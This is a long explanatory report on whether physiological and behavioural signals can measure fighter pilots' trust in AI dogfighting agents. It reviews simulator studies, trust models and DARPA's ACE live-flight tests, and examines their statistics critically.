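The heart and sweat glands respond to the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the body without conscious effort. Its sympathetic branch prepares the body for action by speeding up the heart and making the palms sweat. The parasympathetic branch can slow the heart from one beat to the next, which produces much of the variability in heart rate. A pilot who doubts that the agent will pull out of a dive may feel threatened, which would make the sympathetic branch more active.

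Trust might affect brain signals in another way, because a pilot who doubts the agent has to watch it more closely and think about whether to take over. Researchers using EEG look for this extra mental work in brain rhythms of different speeds, such as theta (4 to 8 cycles a second), alpha (8 to 13) and gamma (above 30). Near-infrared imaging shines light through the forehead. Blood carrying oxygen absorbs this light differently from blood that has given up its oxygen, so the returning light shows where the brain is drawing more oxygen.

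If the agent turns the wrong way and the pilot takes over four seconds later, only EEG is clearly fast enough to change well before the takeover. Heart rate and skin conductance might only just have begun to rise by then. Heart rate variability calculated over the last minute would mostly reflect the 56 seconds before the error. But EEG is so noisy that researchers usually average it over at least a second or two, and often much longer.

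### Arousal or trust?

The main objection to these signals is that they track arousal, meaning how activated the body is, more than trust. Ranes and colleagues left them out of their experiment with Army aviators for this reason.

Skin conductance rises with arousal whether the feeling is pleasant or unpleasant, according to *Multimodal Physiological and Behavioral Measures to Estimate Human States and Decisions* (Neubauer, Schaefer and colleagues, 2020), a review from the Army Research Laboratory. A pilot delighted by a perfect intercept and one alarmed by a bad turn could therefore produce the same reading.

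Workload and fatigue affect the signals too. According to the review, heart rate typically rises and its variability falls as workload increases, while tired people tend to show the opposite. A slow, variable heartbeat an hour into a flight could therefore mean that the pilot trusts the agent, has little to do or is getting drowsy. *Multimodal Feature Selection to Unobtrusively Model Trust, Workload, and Situation Awareness* (Buchner, 2022) suggests this ambiguity may explain why studies disagree about what heart rate shows. A study meant to link heart rate to situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening around them, may have measured workload instead.

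Even a signal that responds strongly to trust would be a poor alarm if it often responded to other things. Suppose a pilot's heart rate jumps in 80 percent of the minutes in which trust falls, and in 30 percent of all other minutes because of hard turns, threats or radio calls. If trust falls in one minute out of 20, the probability that a jump coincides with a fall in trust is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.3) = 0.12.

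About seven out of eight alarms would be false.

The objection is weaker when little except the automation could alarm the person. Someone watching software sort images in a quiet laboratory has few other reasons for a racing heart. Arousal might be a fair indicator of trust there, but it could fail in a fighter aircraft.

### A tiny difference in heart rate

Scielzo and Lin were able to test heart rate as a sign of trust in their F-16 simulator, where participants commanded four CCAs and also gave CONS trust ratings. Each participant wore an optical pulse sensor on the left wrist. The simulator's metal shell interfered with the sensor's wireless connection, and the experimenters lost more data through their own mistakes. The only usable sensor data were pilots' heart rates.

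The researchers expected trust to change around each report that told a pilot whether a decision about a radar track had been right, so they examined the 30 seconds before and after each report. After taking logarithms to reduce noise, they compared heart rate inside these windows with that during the rest of the mission, both relative to the pilot's own average outside the windows. The mean was −0.03 inside the windows (standard deviation 0.28) and −0.01 outside them (standard deviation 0.27). The difference was significant (p < .01), and the paper presents it as a preliminary relationship between heart rate and trust.

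Divided by the typical spread, the difference is

0.02 / 0.275 = 0.07 standard deviations.

Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect. If the readings follow a bell curve, a random reading from inside a window would be lower than one from outside about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

Such a small difference can be statistically significant with enough readings. If every reading is treated as independent, about 2,700 in each group would be enough for p < .01, and a sensor that reports heart rate once a second collects that many in 45 minutes. But readings a second apart from the same pilot are far from independent, so the p-value overstates the evidence.

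The averages may not be accurate enough to show a difference of 0.02. Heart rate outside the windows, measured relative to its own average, should have a mean of zero. The paper reports −0.01, a discrepancy half the size of the effect. The spread also looks too wide. If the logarithms are natural, about a third of the readings for a pilot averaging 80 beats a minute would have been below 60 or above 106, which suggests that much of the variation was sensor noise.

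Even a larger difference would not have shown that heart rate tracks trust, because the windows combined good news, which should raise trust, with bad news, which should lower it. Half of each window also came before the pilot had read the report. Scielzo and Lin could test this more directly by comparing heart rate after good and bad news, or by checking whether heart rate changed with the pilots' CONS ratings.

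### What flight does to the signals

A simulator bolted to the floor also leaves out the physical strain of flying. In a hard turn, acceleration pulls blood towards the legs, and the heart speeds up to maintain blood pressure in the head. The forehead is roughly 30 centimetres above the heart. The pressure needed to lift blood that far is its density times the acceleration times the height:

1,060 × 9.81 × 0.3 ≈ 3,100 pascals, or about 23 millimetres of mercury, for each g.

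At 5 g, blood pressure falls by about 117 millimetres of mercury between the heart and the head, which is nearly all of the peak pressure a healthy heart produces at rest. A near-infrared sensor on the forehead could therefore record a large change in blood supply unrelated to thinking.

Fighter pilots keep blood in their heads by tensing their legs and abdomen and holding their breath, with a quick gasp about every three seconds. This straining raises heart rate and blood pressure. The breathing pattern also affects heart rate variability, because the heart speeds up as a person breathes in and slows as they breathe out. Tense muscles in the jaw, scalp and neck produce voltages that can mask the brain's, especially in the faster EEG rhythms. In a hot cockpit, pilots sweat to cool down, which raises skin conductance. Researchers usually measure skin conductance on the fingers, which a pilot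 needs for the stick and throttle.

These disturbances will often make trust hard to measure just when it may be changing. When an agent suddenly rolls the jet and drops its nose, the pilot may lose trust in the agent, but the manoeuvre itself also changes the pilot's heartbeat, breathing and blood pressure.

*Physiological and Subjective Responses of Pilots during Advanced Air Mobility Flight Testing* (Monk, Fettrow and colleagues, 2024) shows what sensors can record in a real cockpit. NASA and Lockheed Martin fitted two research pilots with a chest strap for heart rate and breathing, a near-infrared sensor on the forehead and eye-tracking glasses. The pilots took turns flying an experimental Sikorsky helicopter with a safety pilot beside them. On most test runs, software detected a conflict with another aircraft and proposed or flew a way around it. On the other ten runs, the pilots only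 checked that the helicopter kept to its flight plan.

The chest strap provided data on all 64 test runs, the near-infrared sensor on 39 and the glasses on 23. The near-infrared sensor slid along the forehead, and its battery sometimes ran out before landing because recording began before the pilot walked to the aircraft. Pilots reported discomfort and sometimes chose not to wear a device. One pilot never wore the glasses because they did not fit with prescription eyeglasses.

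Heart rate tracked how rough the ride was more clearly than it tracked the pilots' mental state. It rose by an average of 5.2 beats a minute during runs that pilots rated as rough and fell by 1.5 during smooth ones. It had almost no correlation with the workload ratings that pilots gave after each run (r = 0.09). The near-infrared signal's correlation with those ratings was in the wrong direction and not significant (r = −0.27). However, every workload rating was between 3 and 7 on a 10-point scale, so there was little variation for a sensor to detect.

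Pilots also rated the ride as rougher when the software manoeuvred without asking for consent (5.8 out of 10) than when they flew the manoeuvre by hand (4.0). Heart rate did not differ significantly between automated and manual runs in this small sample. But if software flies more roughly than a person and rough flying raises heart rate, a pilot's heart rate could rise whenever the software takes control. The aircraft could then wrongly classify this rise as distrust, even in a pilot who trusts the software.

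Monk and colleagues did not ask the pilots about trust, so their flights can't show whether any signal tracks trust. They also averaged each signal over a run of about two minutes or compared the start of the run with the end, so they could have missed a reaction that lasted 15 seconds. A fighter would be a harsher test than their helicopter, which stayed close to 1 g, but the chest strap at least seems worth trying in one.

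### Can a combination of signals separate trust from stress?

Supporters of bodily measures accept that a single signal cannot identify a mental state. Neubauer and colleagues propose combining several, because states that look alike in one signal may differ in another. For instance, people are aroused whether they feel threatened by a task or up to it. According to their review, when people feel threatened, their blood vessels tighten and their heart pumps the same amount of blood or less. When they feel up to the task, the vessels relax and the heart pumps more. Combining these signals separates the two kinds of arousal but does not show trust, since a pilot can feel up to a mission without trusting the agent.

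Data about the task can help rule out causes other than trust. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (2023) recommends comparing bodily signals with what is happening in the task and with behaviour such as reliance. A fighter already records its acceleration, the threats around it and the pilot's actions. Suppose a pilot's heart rate rises by 20 beats a minute during a turn, and past flights suggest that the turn accounts for 12 and the extra workload for 6. That leaves 2 beats for other causes, which may include trust. If the estimate could be off by 8 beats either way, those 2 beats could simply be error.

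This approach is unreliable when the causes always occur together. A serious mistake by the agent lowers trust, frightens the pilot and creates extra work, all within seconds. A model trained only on such mistakes could learn to detect fear or workload and still appear to predict trust. To check whether the model detects trust itself, researchers would have to vary trust while keeping danger and workload the same, for example by telling pilots before identical flights that the agent had performed well or badly in earlier tests.

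In data from 15 people who docked a simulated spacecraft, Buchner found that models using both bodily signals and task actions estimated trust better than models using only one. This suggests that the two kinds of measure carry different information, but it doesn't show that the information in the bodily signals is specific to trust.

### Early classifiers

For about a decade, researchers have trained software to classify people as trusting or distrusting from such signals. In 2016, Wan-Lin Hu and colleagues recorded EEG and skin conductance while people judged whether to believe an obstacle sensor in a simulated car. They reduced a large set of measurements to ten and built a separate model for each person. The models averaged about 72 percent accuracy. In 2022, Sanghyun Choo and Chang Nam reported about 94 percent accuracy with a neural network that used EEG.

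The rise from 72 to 94 percent doesn't by itself show progress, because accuracy depends on the task, the labels and the test. Distinguishing people who have just seen automation fail from people who have seen it work is easier than detecting a gradual loss of trust. It is also easier to classify new data from a person the classifier was trained on than data from a stranger, especially if the training and test data come from the same few minutes. In a repeated task with a robot, Alzahrani found that heart rate and skin temperature differed significantly between people who trusted the robot and people who did not, but the best classifier was only 68.6 percent accurate.

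Researchers who search many signals will also find some that match trust by chance. Crowell, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Potential Indicators of Team Trust*, examined about 300 physiological and behavioural variables from soldiers in a combat vehicle simulator. Heart rate, its variability, breathing rate and several EEG measures correlated with the soldiers' trust in autonomy. But if none of the 300 variables had any real relationship with trust, about 15 would still pass the usual test for significance:

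300 × 0.05 = 15.

The researchers compared the variables with more than one questionnaire, which made chance findings more likely. They described the work as exploratory and planned to check the results on larger data sets.

### The Colorado models

Buchner's work was part of a longer effort at the University of Colorado Boulder to predict trust as a continuous score. In *Psychophysiological Models of Cognitive States Can Be Operator-Agnostic*, Richardson, Buchner and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could work for people it had not been trained on. They used data from ten people who supervised a space habitat's simulated life-support system while an autonomous system suggested how to deal with faults. Each participant completed 15 trials of 50 to 95 seconds. Sensors recorded their heart and eye activity, breathing and skin conductance during the trials, and they filled in a trust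 questionnaire after each one.

The team reported accuracy as Q², which compares a model's errors on data held back from training with the errors of always guessing the average:

Q² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

Richardson and colleagues left out one person at a time, fitted the model to the other nine and predicted the missing person's trust. The predictions had a Q² of 0.58, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. That is a good score for people the model was not fitted to, but the test was not fully blind because the researchers had chosen the model's 25 predictors using data from all ten people. With so few people, predictors chosen this way may fit the left-out person partly by luck.

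Adding personal information, such as questionnaire answers about attitudes to automation, raised Q² from 0.61 to 0.63 for new trials by people in the training data, but lowered it from 0.58 to 0.54 for people left out of training. The differences are small, but we would expect them if the model used the personal information partly to identify individuals.

In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (2025), Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues held back their test data before choosing predictors, and they used more sensors and far more trust ratings. Twelve people searched for troop movements in simulated satellite data. An autonomous system marked each satellite's data as containing troops or not, and participants could accept the result or check it against the images. As a second task, they chose places on a map for the satellites to photograph.

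Each participant came in on four days and worked with a different version of the system each day. It was right either 67 or 84 percent of the time, and explained itself in either terse or natural language. A day had six trials of six minutes. Every 45 seconds the task paused, and participants moved a slider to show how much they trusted the system. This produced

12 people × 4 days × 6 trials × 8 ratings = 2,304 ratings.

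Participants wore sensors for heart activity, breathing, skin conductance, EEG, near-infrared imaging and gaze. The team calculated about 680 measurements for each 45-second period, including task actions such as how often people checked the system's results. They added background information such as age and attitudes to automation, then used a statistical method called LASSO to discard measurements that added little to the predictions. The models kept about 320 predictors on average, or roughly one for every six ratings in the training data.

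To test the model, the researchers held back one random trial per person per day and trained it on the other five, repeating the process ten times. Mean Q² on the unseen trials was 0.64, and the typical error was 0.13 on a trust scale from 0 to 1. Always guessing the average would have given an error of about 0.21, calculated from these two figures, so the model's error was roughly 40 percent lower.

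These scores do not show how much the bodily signals contributed. Imagine one person whose trust averages 0.9 and another whose trust averages 0.2, with ratings that typically stray 0.1 from those averages. A model that always predicted each person's average would score

Q² = 1 − 0.1² / (0.35² + 0.1²) = 0.92

without following a single change in trust.

Rindfuss and colleagues' model could have gained accuracy in this way. It was trained on other trials from every test participant, including five from the same day with the same version of the system. Some participants reported consistently high or low trust. A linear model needs only 11 suitable pieces of background information to give each of 12 people a separate baseline. The version fitted to all the data kept 14 pieces of background information. One of the available task measurements was also a self-report. People said after a trial how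 much they had relied on the system, so an aircraft could not use that answer during the trial.

A comparison with a model that used only task actions and background information would show what the sensors added. Rindfuss and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could realistically wear all six sensors in an operational setting, and they leave for future work the question of how few would be enough.

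When the researchers tested the model on people whose data they hadn't used to train it, its predictions got worse because participants differed so much from one another. A squadron would therefore probably have to record each pilot's signals and trust ratings over several flights before using such a model. The paper doesn't report how much worse the predictions were.

In plots of the unseen trials, the model's predictions and the trust people reported generally rose and fell together. The predictions were less accurate for two people whose trust swung sharply from one rating to the next. In one set of tests, their typical errors were 0.15 and 0.21, compared with 0.07 for the person the model predicted best. Rindfuss and colleagues think that fitting one model to everyone smoothed out these swings. For a pilot supervising an agent, sudden swings are the changes that matter most, and a model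 that estimates trust once every 45 seconds may miss them.

### Following trust with EEG alone

Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues (2026), a related team at the University of California, Davis and Colorado, tried to follow such changes with EEG alone in *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference*. Ten people did a version of the satellite task in trials of about 11 minutes, rating their trust every 30 seconds while a cap with 62 electrodes recorded their EEG.

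Most earlier models treated each moment separately. Qin and colleagues built one that assumes trust depends partly on what it was a moment ago. It compresses 372 EEG measurements into two numbers, estimates how those numbers change over time and converts them into a trust score. The correlation between predicted and reported trust, calculated for each person, averaged 0.60, compared with 0.49 for a simpler model that also used the past and 0.36 for one that treated each moment separately. The new model's typical error was clearly smaller than that of the model that ignored the past, but not clearly smaller than that of the simpler model that used it.

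The improvement supports including a pilot's recent history in a trust monitor. It is less certain how much of the result comes from brain activity linked to trust. The model relied heavily on slow rhythms at the front of the head, where blinks and eye movements also produce strong signals. The team used a standard method to remove the eye signals, but it seldom removes them completely. The cap may also have sat slightly differently each day. Participants used a different version of the system each day, so a model that recognised the day from the cap's position could predict part of their trust without detecting trust itself.

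Qin and colleagues tested the model on new trials from people already in its training data, not on new people. They also analysed the recordings afterwards, using EEG from later in a trial to refine the model's estimates of trust earlier in that trial. An aircraft would have only the signals up to the present moment. The same method can work with only those signals, but the published accuracy is for the version that also used later EEG.

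## What did the live-flight dogfight experiments find?

Researchers at the University of Iowa used their sensors in real flight, where, unlike in a simulator, a pilot who misjudges an agent can get hurt. Small jets flew mock dogfights while a pilot in the back seat worked on another task. The flights were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), the DARPA programme that also put AI agents in control of the X-62A. They showed that sensors on an aircraft can record possible signs of trust during a dogfight. It is much less certain how closely those signs follow trust, partly because a person moved the controls in at least some of the flights.

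### Why a dogfighting programme studied trust

DARPA launched ACE in 2019 even though it expected dogfights to be rare in future wars. DARPA's *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019) presents the programme mainly as a way to give pilots confidence that AI can handle a demanding fight. New fighter pilots likewise learn to dogfight early because it builds skill and trust under pressure.

DARPA's *Air Combat Evolution* sets out a division of labour in which the pilot may choose the overall strategy, targets and weapons, while software handles the manoeuvres and tactics of each engagement. This only helps if the pilot can look away from the fight, so DARPA wanted pilots to be able to trust the software at close range before it moved on to fights beyond visual range.

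The programme announcement promised methods to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" trust in combat autonomy, according to Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen*. Calibrating trust can conflict with increasing it, because if an agent flies badly, calibration may mean lowering the pilot's trust.

ACE's first well-known result concerned the agents' skill. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how AI agents from eight teams competed in simulated F-16s in August 2020, and how the winner then beat an F-16 pilot wearing a virtual reality headset in all five fights. In Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations*, Javorsek, who managed ACE at the time, warned that earlier AI systems had performed badly when moved to the real world because some relied too much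 on quirks of the simulation. A pilot who knew only the 5–0 score could easily have trusted the same agent too much on its first real flight.

A separate group within ACE studied the pilots' trust. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021) reports that SoarTech, a US software company, led the first phase with Collins Aerospace, Raytheon and Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory. The group modelled trust from the pilots' actions and physiological data, and tried out a cockpit display meant to show how trustworthy the agent was. The planned next step was to compare the pilots' trust with what the agents could actually do.

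### How the L-29 flights worked

The Iowa laboratory used L-29s, two-seat jet trainers nearly 60 years old and fitted with modern displays and sensors. The evaluation pilot, whose trust the researchers wanted to measure, sat in the back. While the aircraft manoeuvred against an adversary, this pilot did a mission manager's task, which stood in for the battle decisions that ACE would leave to people. The researchers recorded how long the pilot went without disengaging the autonomy.

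The extra task makes the pilot's gaze informative about trust. With nothing else to do, a pilot might watch the agent out of interest and be hard to tell apart from one who distrusts it. When the pilot has another task to finish, looking at the agent takes time away from that task, so the pilot has a reason to check only as often as seems necessary. Javorsek showed the same idea in a slide, with the pilot's attention divided between a semi-automated dogfight and a mission commander's task.

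Sensors tracked where the pilot's head and eyes were pointed and measured physical responses. Iowa researchers had earlier estimated workload in tactical flights from the heart's electrical activity. Taylor's SoarTech presentation *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (2022) lists heart rate, skin conductance and eye tracking as possible inputs to a trust estimate during a dogfight, along with takeovers and attention to other tasks.

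Head tracking is a useful backup because it can show that a pilot has turned towards the window even when the eye cameras can't detect the pilot's eyes. It can't show whether the pilot is looking at the adversary, the horizon or the ground.

### Who was flying?

In early L-29 flights, the AI agent generated control inputs and a safety pilot in the front seat carried them out, so that the AI seemed to the pilot in the back to be flying the aircraft. Researchers call this a Wizard of Oz design. The War Zone's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA’s Virtual Dogfights* and Aerospace Testing International give the same account of the flights.

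Other live-flight studies also used a stand-in for autonomous control. In *Measuring Perceived Agent Appropriateness in a Live-Flight Human-Autonomy Teaming Scenario* (Lyons, Highland and colleagues, 2022), a human pilot flew as the agent directed. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* tested a system for guiding pilots' attention. The combat manoeuvres were real, but the researchers simulated the agents' control of the aircraft.

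*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) is the fullest attempt to measure trust during a dogfight. It describes an autonomous agent controlling the aircraft, but a person was probably flying it. Schnell directs the Iowa laboratory, and accounts of its ACE flights from about that time describe a safety pilot at the controls.

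Having a safety pilot carry out the agent's commands lowers the risk that the agent poses to the evaluation pilot in the back seat, and trust in Lee and See's sense requires having something to lose. The evaluation pilots were in a real jet, but the safety pilot could ignore a command to dive into the ground. If the agent gives a dangerous command in one engagement out of 100, and the safety pilot refuses 99 percent of those commands, the jet follows a dangerous command in only one engagement out of 10,000. An evaluation pilot who understands this may hardly check the agent at all, because they trust the safety pilot.

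Even an evaluation pilot who fully believed that the AI was flying the L-29 would have known that a safety pilot was on board, and the evaluation pilot's life depended mostly on that person. Highland has said that in the intended use of ACE, once the autonomy is on and a fight begins, the pilot is "putting his or her life in the hands of an AI algorithm", according to Corridor Business Journal's *UI flight expert briefs DARPA on AI in aerial combat*.

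The safety pilot may also have changed how the agent seemed to fly. Taylor notes that dogfighting software reassesses the fight continually, often several times a second. A safety pilot carrying out its inputs by hand would probably smooth out the quickest corrections, so the pilot behind would feel something closer to human flying, which could raise trust. But the test pilots of Ribbit's self-flying light aircraft accepted larger movements when they were flying than when the software was, so believing that an AI is flying may make even ordinary manoeuvres feel worse.

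The L-29 still exposed pilots to sustained acceleration and some real danger, which a simulator on the ground does not. Researchers may also no longer need a person between the agent and the controls. The War Zone's *Skunk Works Tests Sees AI-Enabled L-29 Jets Fly Mock Air-To-Air Mission* describes later Lockheed Martin tests in which AI sent commands directly to the autopilots of the laboratory's L-29s. If pilots flew the same engagements with and without that person, researchers could see whether the pilots check more often without one.

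### Nine pilots and three indicators

Highland and colleagues recruited nine evaluation pilots through the Air Force Test Pilot School, which also funded the work. The experiment had nine vignettes, short combat scenarios meant to resemble real operations. In each, the pilot did a mission manager's task and monitored the agent during a dogfight, while the researchers recorded eye movements, workload and performance on the task.

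The researchers proposed three indicators of trust that a computer could calculate during the flight: disengagement of the autonomy, the pilot's workload, and a measure they call the human cross-check ratio of autonomy. They report validating these indicators against traditional self-reports of trust. The paper's abstract does not define the ratio or give statistics for the comparison.

Javorsek's description of the L-29 flights suggests what the ratio measures. He said that the team looked at how much the pilot checked on the autonomy by looking out of the window, and compared this with the time spent on the battle management task. The simplest version would be

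R = time spent checking the autonomy / time spent on the mission task.

If a pilot spends 12 seconds of a minute checking the agent and 40 on the task, R is 12/40 = 0.3. If the agent then makes an odd turn and the pilot spends 24 seconds of the next minute checking it and 30 on the task, R rises to 0.8.

A ratio like this can also change when the amount of checking does not. If the pilot runs out of things to do, they might still spend 12 seconds checking but only 20 on the task, which doubles R to 0.6. R is therefore comparable between minutes only when the task is about equally demanding in each.

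Looking out of the window is also an uncertain sign of checking. A pilot may look for the adversary to plan the next move, or watch the horizon to avoid disorientation. In a fight beyond visual range, there may be little to see outside, and the pilot would do any checking on the displays, some of which are also needed for the mission task. ACE's designers saw the dogfight as a step towards such fights, but the ratio would have to be redefined for them.

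The three indicators are more useful together. A pilot who rarely checks the agent may well trust it if their workload is low, but if they are overloaded, they may not have time to look. If the pilot never took over, the disengagement record would be the same in both cases.

### What can nine pilots show?

Comparing an indicator with a questionnaire can answer two questions, but nine pilots are enough for only one of them. They are too few to answer the first, which is whether pilots who trust the agent more than their colleagues do also check it less. With one average per pilot, a correlation must reach 0.67 to be significant at the usual 0.05 level. If the true correlation were 0.5, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in four.

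The other question is whether a given pilot checks more in the vignettes in which they trust the agent less. If trust and checking were unrelated, each pilot would have an even chance of showing this pattern. The probability that at least eight of the nine would show it is

(9 + 1) / 2⁹ = 0.02.

A consistent result within pilots could therefore be convincing even in a small group. It is also the more useful result for an aircraft that has to detect changes in its own pilot.

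Disengagements are harder to study in such a small experiment. If every pilot flew every vignette, there were 81 engagements. If pilots had taken over in one of every 20, the researchers would have had only about four takeovers to compare with the questionnaires.

Agreement with a questionnaire also can't show that a real-time indicator changes at the right time. Suppose a pilot's cross-check ratio jumps for ten seconds and the pilot later gives the whole vignette a low trust rating. The two measures agree, but the jump may have come before the pilot lost trust, after it, or at some unrelated moment. To test the timing, researchers would need trust ratings during the vignette, and giving them would distract the pilot from the mission task.

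Test pilots may also check more than other pilots. Their job is to find faults in aircraft, so they may watch a new agent closely even when they expect it to do well. A threshold for overtrust based on their behaviour could wrongly class ordinary squadron pilots as overtrusting because they check less.

Highland and colleagues call their work the first real-time measurement of objective trust indicators in operationally relevant live flight. The claim is plausible with all those qualifiers. They also state more broadly that nobody had yet studied trust in autonomy in high-risk situations such as dogfighting. This is more doubtful, because Cacanindin, Johnson and Lyons had already done a case study of test pilots' trust in the automatic ground collision avoidance system. If a safety pilot flew Highland's aircraft, the study measured trust in something that only appeared to be autonomous, and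 the claim to be first needs that qualifier too.

Highland and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet classified the trust they measured as appropriate trust, overtrust or undertrust. A cross-check ratio of 0.1, a low workload and no disengagements would be reasonable while the agent is winning safely, but would suggest overtrust if the agent were descending towards the minimum altitude with no sign of levelling off.

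### How the phase of the fight affects workload

Workload is an awkward indicator of trust because it depends so much on the fight itself. In *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, a master's thesis that Schnell supervised, Thompson (2022) studied which phases of air combat raise or lower the pilot's workload while an autonomous pilot flies. The public abstract lists the distance between the aircraft, their relative positions, the pilot's other tasks and the information on the displays as possible causes, but does not report which of them mattered.

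Any strong effect of this kind could hide a change in trust. Suppose a pilot's workload averages 40 on a 100-point scale when the aircraft are far apart and 70 when they are turning close together. In an engagement with 30 percent of the time at close range, the average is

0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 40 = 49.

When 70 percent of the time is at close range, the average is 61 percent. The geometry of the fight alone produces the 12-point difference, even if the pilot trusts the agent equally in both engagements. An analyst looking only at these averages could not detect five points of extra monitoring caused by distrust.

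The other two indicators probably depend on the phase as well. When the adversary is close, there is more to see outside and less time to correct a mistake, so a pilot may look out more and take over sooner. All three indicators could then suggest distrust simply because the jets are close. Comparing each moment with others at a similar distance and angle would help, but it would leave less data for each comparison, which is a serious problem with nine pilots.

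Thompson's question also matters apart from trust. Designers need to know when the pilot has attention to spare, and even a pilot who fully trusts the agent may have none during a hard turn.

### How the opponent affects judgments of the agent

Lyons and colleagues had six Test Pilot School students rate how appropriate the agent's behaviour was in each dogfight, which is a narrower question than how much they trusted it. The students used a scale that the researchers had developed for this purpose. Their ratings varied with the adversary's level of difficulty, which was low, medium or high.

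Pilots may rate an agent lower against a harder opponent because its tactics really are worse in a difficult fight. In that case, trust that fell with the ratings would be well calibrated. But pilots may also blame the agent for losing a fight that nobody could have won. Experienced instructors could help separate these explanations by rating recordings of the agent's manoeuvres without seeing how each fight ended.

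The difficulty of the opponent could also make an indicator look more valid than it is. A stronger adversary may lead pilots to check more often, and separately lead them to give lower trust ratings after the fight. If difficulty has a correlation of 0.7 with checking and −0.7 with the ratings, it will produce a correlation between the two of

0.7 × (−0.7) = −0.49,

even if trust has no effect on checking. If Highland's nine vignettes differed in difficulty, this could account for some of the agreement between indicators and questionnaires. It would also undermine the comparison within pilots, since every pilot would check more and trust less in the same hard vignettes. Researchers could avoid this by comparing only vignettes with equally difficult opponents.

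Ratings of appropriateness may help explain takeovers, because a pilot who considers the agent's turn appropriate but takes over anyway probably has a reason other than distrust. But six students can't show how a typical fighter pilot would use the scale. A human pilot also carried out the agent's directions, so the students' ratings may partly reflect how well that pilot flew.

### What the X-62A flights reported about trust

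DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that AI agents from four organisations controlled the X-62A in fights against simulated adversaries in December 2022, with a safety pilot on board to take over if necessary. The agents had no major problems, but the results differed in some ways from those in simulation. DARPA had skipped a planned phase with smaller aircraft, which saved a year or more.

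In late January 2023, the Test Pilot School hosted the ACE Trust Capstone, which used simulators to gauge how well pilots and agents were aligned. DARPA planned to follow it with trust-calibration flights in the X-62A later that year. DARPA does not appear to have published trust scores from either.

The public results from the X-62A mostly concern the agents. In 2023, they fought a human-piloted F-16 at close range, which DARPA (2024) describes as a first. The commandant of the Test Pilot School told reporters that the agents "performed well in general" (Breaking Defense, 2024). Edwards Air Force Base reported that the safety pilots could disengage the AI but never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights.

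That is encouraging evidence about the agents, but it shows little about how a fighter pilot would trust them, because the safety pilots were there to watch the AI, while a pilot using ACE as intended would be busy with the wider battle.

The X-62A can also disengage an agent automatically. The Air Current describes a system of "safety trips" that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disengages the experimental controls, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to the safety pilot. Counting these trips as pilot disengagements would make pilots seem less trusting than they were. Pilots may also let an agent go further when they expect a trip to catch its mistakes, much as an L-29 pilot may rely on the person in front.

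Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot and a safety pilot for ACE, said that after a trip, things still seem to be going badly before they slowly improve. A pilot's heart rate might therefore keep rising after the agent has stopped flying the aircraft. Software that estimated trust from heart rate would need the time of each trip, or it could misclassify alarm at the recovery as distrust of the agent.

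In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the front seat of the X-62A while AI flew it in a mock dogfight (Fortune, 2024). The flight was a public show of confidence, but it did not measure trust in the AI, since a passenger can agree to such a flight because he trusts the safety pilot, the engineers or the maintenance crew.

Later X-62A projects tested new abilities, including missile evasion. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports that Test Pilot School students helped develop, simulate and fly the evasion agent. Their trust would be a poor guide to that of a squadron pilot who receives the finished software, because they know more about the agent's weaknesses and may also be more attached to it.

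ACE's trust research continued in the L-29s. In October 2024, Kohler reported in *USAF Test Pilot School and the Operator Performance Laboratory partner* that two of the jets had spent thirty days at Edwards, partly for Have Fortitude, an instructor research project on trust in autonomy. Major Kyle Smith, a test pilot and doctoral student at Iowa, said the deployment had produced data for several research efforts. In Smith and Schnell's January 2026 paper, *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, pilots reported more trust when the attention system was on.

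## How can an aircraft detect misplaced trust and respond to it?

An aircraft could not decide how to respond from a pilot's trust alone, even if it could measure that trust perfectly. If trust drops during an engagement, the pilot may have noticed that the agent is failing, or may have been alarmed by a sound manoeuvre. The aircraft should help only in the second case. To tell the cases apart, it also needs to know how well the agent is likely to do and how well the pilot would do instead. Highland and colleagues left the task of distinguishing them to future work.

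### A test based on choices

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, built a test for misplaced trust from three probabilities:

- P_auto is the chance that the automation will succeed at a task.
- P_trust is the user's estimate of P_auto, which they treat as the user's trust.
- P_man is the chance that the user would succeed at the task by hand.

A user overtrusts the automation if they think it is better at the task than they are, when in fact they are better. Undertrust is the reverse. If P̂_man is the user's own estimate of P_man, the conditions are:

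Overtrust: P_trust > P̂_man and P_man > P_auto

Undertrust: P_trust < P̂_man and P_man < P_auto

This test has the advantage that users don't have to report how much they trust the automation. If they leave a task to it, the test assumes that P_trust is higher than P̂_man. The system then only has to determine whether the user or the automation actually performs the task better.

Suppose a pilot correctly judges that they have a 70% chance of success if they fly an intercept by hand. They think the agent has an 80% chance, but it really has a 55% chance. The pilot therefore leaves the agent in control, and this overtrust lowers the chance of success by 15 percentage points.

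Now suppose the pilot thinks the agent's chance of success is 0.95 when it is really 0.80. The estimate is still 15 points too high, so the pilot overtrusts the agent by Lee and See's definition, but the test raises no flag because relying on the agent is the right choice. Not warning the pilot is sensible, since a warning might persuade them to take over and cut the chance of success from 0.80 to 0.70. But the error could do harm later. If cloud reduces the agent's chance to 0.60, the pilot's estimate has to fall by more than 25 points before they take over.

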